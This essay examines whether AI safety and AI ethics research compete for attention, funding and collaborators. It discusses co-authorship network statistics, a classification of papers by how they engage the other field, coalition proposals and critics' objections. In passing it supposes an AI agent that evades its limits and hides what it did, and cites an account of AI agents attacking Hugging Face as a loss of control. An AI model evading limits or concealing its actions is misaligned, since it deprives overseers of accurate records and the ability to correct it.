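The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom". Hoes was therefore probably not hoping to clear the safety community of blame.

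The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a newspaper editor with one free page has to choose between them. The control group also read no headlines, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction usually prints it in place of something else.

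### Money, staff and legislators' time

Most of the original complaints were about institutions, so surveys of the public can't test them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which doesn't show what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Lazar and Nelson (2023) write in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The investment in safety research may have displaced the work on current harms, but the companies might have cut those teams anyway to save money. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with companies that did not increase their spending on safety research.

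*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee also accepted that it couldn't rule out catastrophe. Its warning shows that legislators considered distraction possible, but not that any bill on present harms failed because of it.

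A document of limited length is the clearest example of a fixed pool of attention. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope for 2026, though these topics need not lose attention overall if other assessments take them up. Roytburg and Miller say that international safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness, which is truer of the 2026 edition than of the 2025 edition they cite.

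The two sets of problems are most likely to compete for attention over short periods and inside single institutions. A committee with time for only one more hearing before the summer has to choose between them. Over several years, a legislature can set up a second committee, and public alarm about AI of any kind may persuade it to do so.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller's study bears on staff, or at least on which researchers work together. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 terms from safety research and 102 from ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442. To study collaboration, they took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had co-written one.

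They report that 83.1% of the links stay within one community. The figure is 73.5% for links that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% for links that involve an ethics researcher. These percentages are consistent with one another if there are only two communities. Of every 100 links, about 47 would then join two safety researchers, 36 would join two ethics researchers, and 17 would join one of each. The separation is real, because only about half of the links would stay within a community if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field.

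But 51% of those 4,564 authors belong to neither group, because their papers contain both safety and ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these "mixed" authors out of the 83.1% or to have assigned each to the nearer side. If they left them out, the figure describes only the more specialised half. If they assigned them to a side, they counted some partnerships between a specialist and someone who works on both subjects as partnerships within one field.

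The 51% figure also needs caution, because a single ethics term is enough to make a safety researcher "mixed". If authors had picked their papers at random from the whole collection, 59% of authors with exactly two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. So researchers do specialise, but many have at least touched on the other subject.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract adds that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results concern authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so this reliance on a few people is largely not specific to the divide between the fields. Most research networks are connected by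 a few prolific people. The distance between the fields is better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

None of this establishes that the fields compete. Two groups that never write together may have different funders and so no reason to compete for money. Authors who work on both subjects have to divide limited time between them, even though their work looks like evidence of harmony.

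### Silence more than conflict

A larger share of the literature simply ignores the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. They distinguish four ways in which a paper can treat the other field, and used a language model to sort the 3,536 papers whose full text they could get:

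| Mode | What a paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other field | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or barely mentions it | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledges both sets of concerns but keeps them apart | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Works on a shared problem and states the disagreements | 1.2% | 2.1% |

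Of the papers, 32 are confrontational and 59 build bridges between the fields. Ethics accounts for 26 of the confrontational papers and safety for six, which agrees with Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mostly from ethics. But open hostility is rare in formal papers from both fields. Posts on social media and blogs may be much more hostile.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions. But their scoring can detect only that a paper doesn't discuss them, which is often because they fall outside its topic. A paper on measuring loan refusals, for example, has no need to discuss superintelligence.

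The small numbers also depend on how the language model classified the papers. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including 100 that the model had classified as disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, up to about 3% of the disengaged papers, or roughly 100, could belong in one of the other three modes. Those modes together contain 163 papers.

### Plans for joint work

Baum's plan is to replace the two factions with a different pair. "Intellectualists" want to develop AI for its own sake, while "societalists" want to develop it for its effects on society. Crawford and someone who fears superintelligence would both be societalists, and would have three things to do together:

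- **Norms:** persuade AI researchers that the effects of their work on society are part of their job.
- **Research:** work on technical problems that matter for any AI. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which people in both factions praised.
- **Policy:** create government jobs for people who understand AI, and institutions that will still be useful when the technology changes.

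Baum recommends emphasising near-term AI, because researchers and officials already care about it, and hopes that some of those who join will later care about the long term too. This is a sensible way to enlarge a coalition, but a presentist could fairly resent it. Someone who works on discrimination because it is unjust may not want that work used to recruit people for another campaign.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead of extinction. This gives safety campaigners a tactical reason to talk about present harms, so ethics researchers have reason to question whether the campaigners' concern about those harms is sincere.

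In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas borrow from legal theory the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons without trying to settle which reasons are right. Suppose a law required banks to keep logs that their AI agents can't alter. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could both support it without sharing a view of the future, the first because refused applicants need evidence for an appeal, and the second because an agent that evades its limits might also hide what it did.

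The March letter shows how joint work can fail even when both sides agree on a policy. The letter called for watermarks and similar measures, which its critics had already recommended in their own 2021 paper. But it also warned about powerful digital minds, and anyone who signed would have endorsed those warnings too. An agreement of the kind Stix and Maas describe would have included the watermarks but not the reasons for them.

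The more detailed a policy becomes, the harder it is to leave out the reasons for it. The supporters of the log law would soon have to decide who may read the logs. The applicant's advocate would want applicants to see them, while the safety researcher might want to keep secret some entries that could help people misuse the agent. They would then have to discuss what the law is for.

In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's critical bridging, researchers from both fields choose a shared problem, state where they disagree, and then design tests, standards or rules together. One subject Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose is how safeguards interfere with each other. Earlier researchers found, for example, that methods for making language models less toxic could bias them against marginalised groups. A bank that filtered abusive messages to its office agent might also block complaints from customers who write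 in a dialect. To decide whether to keep the filter, the bank would need to know both how much abuse it stops, which a safety team could measure, and whose complaints it blocks, which an ethics team could measure.

So far, most of the bridging has been about values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged ones, although shared technical problems might seem easier to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding and other institutional pressures out of their study, and acknowledge that these may be the main causes of the conflict, in which case a good list of shared problems won't be enough to resolve it.

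Bristow and colleagues offer more practical advice. An organisation can give different teams responsibility for different concerns, so they don't have to argue over one agenda. People can test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did. They can also act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when the other side is right. A safety researcher who praises a loan audit may persuade other safety researchers more than another ethicist would.

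### The case against an alliance

Some critics don't want an alliance on any of these terms. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the four who answered the March letter, still rejects the safety community's central claim. In a 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she presents with Alex Hanna, she objected to a speaker who raised a frightening possibility and then treated it as already happening. This is Nordmann's complaint about the vanishing "if". People who think a danger is imaginary have a reason not to campaign against it, even if those who believe in it are polite.

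Gebru and colleagues also argue that the language campaigners use to warn about powerful digital minds makes existing systems sound more capable than they are, and makes the system seem responsible instead of the company that built it. On this view, an ethics researcher who joins such a campaign damages their own cause even if the resulting law is good.

This objection is strong against the letter's wording but weaker against AI safety in general. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face describes what the agents did and wrote, and California's lawsuit over the attack names OpenAI. People can take the loss of control over an AI system seriously and still hold its maker responsible. The attack also makes it harder to call all such dangers hypothetical, though it was far less severe than human extinction would be.

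Häggström reports a different objection from Émile Torres. Many people in AI safety share intellectual roots with those who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and Torres expects them to change sides once they think they have solved the control problem. Häggström finds some support for this in the behavior of the heads of the leading AI companies, who signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. But Häggström still favors an alliance, because people who want to slow AI down over either set of problems face the same opponents, the "accelerationists", who think that caution and regulation are the real threat.

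Whether Torres is right matters more for a lasting movement than for a single law. If safety campaigners helped pass the log law and changed sides five years later, banks would still have to keep the logs. A shared organisation would be riskier, because a departing partner could take its money, staff and government contacts with it.

Gebru and colleagues also want the people most affected by AI to have a say in the rules, including gig workers, migrants and the workers who filter disturbing outputs. Safety and ethics researchers could agree on an entire bill without meeting this demand, since both groups consist largely of academics and professionals. For the log law, the researchers could start by asking people who have been refused bank loans what information they would need from the log.
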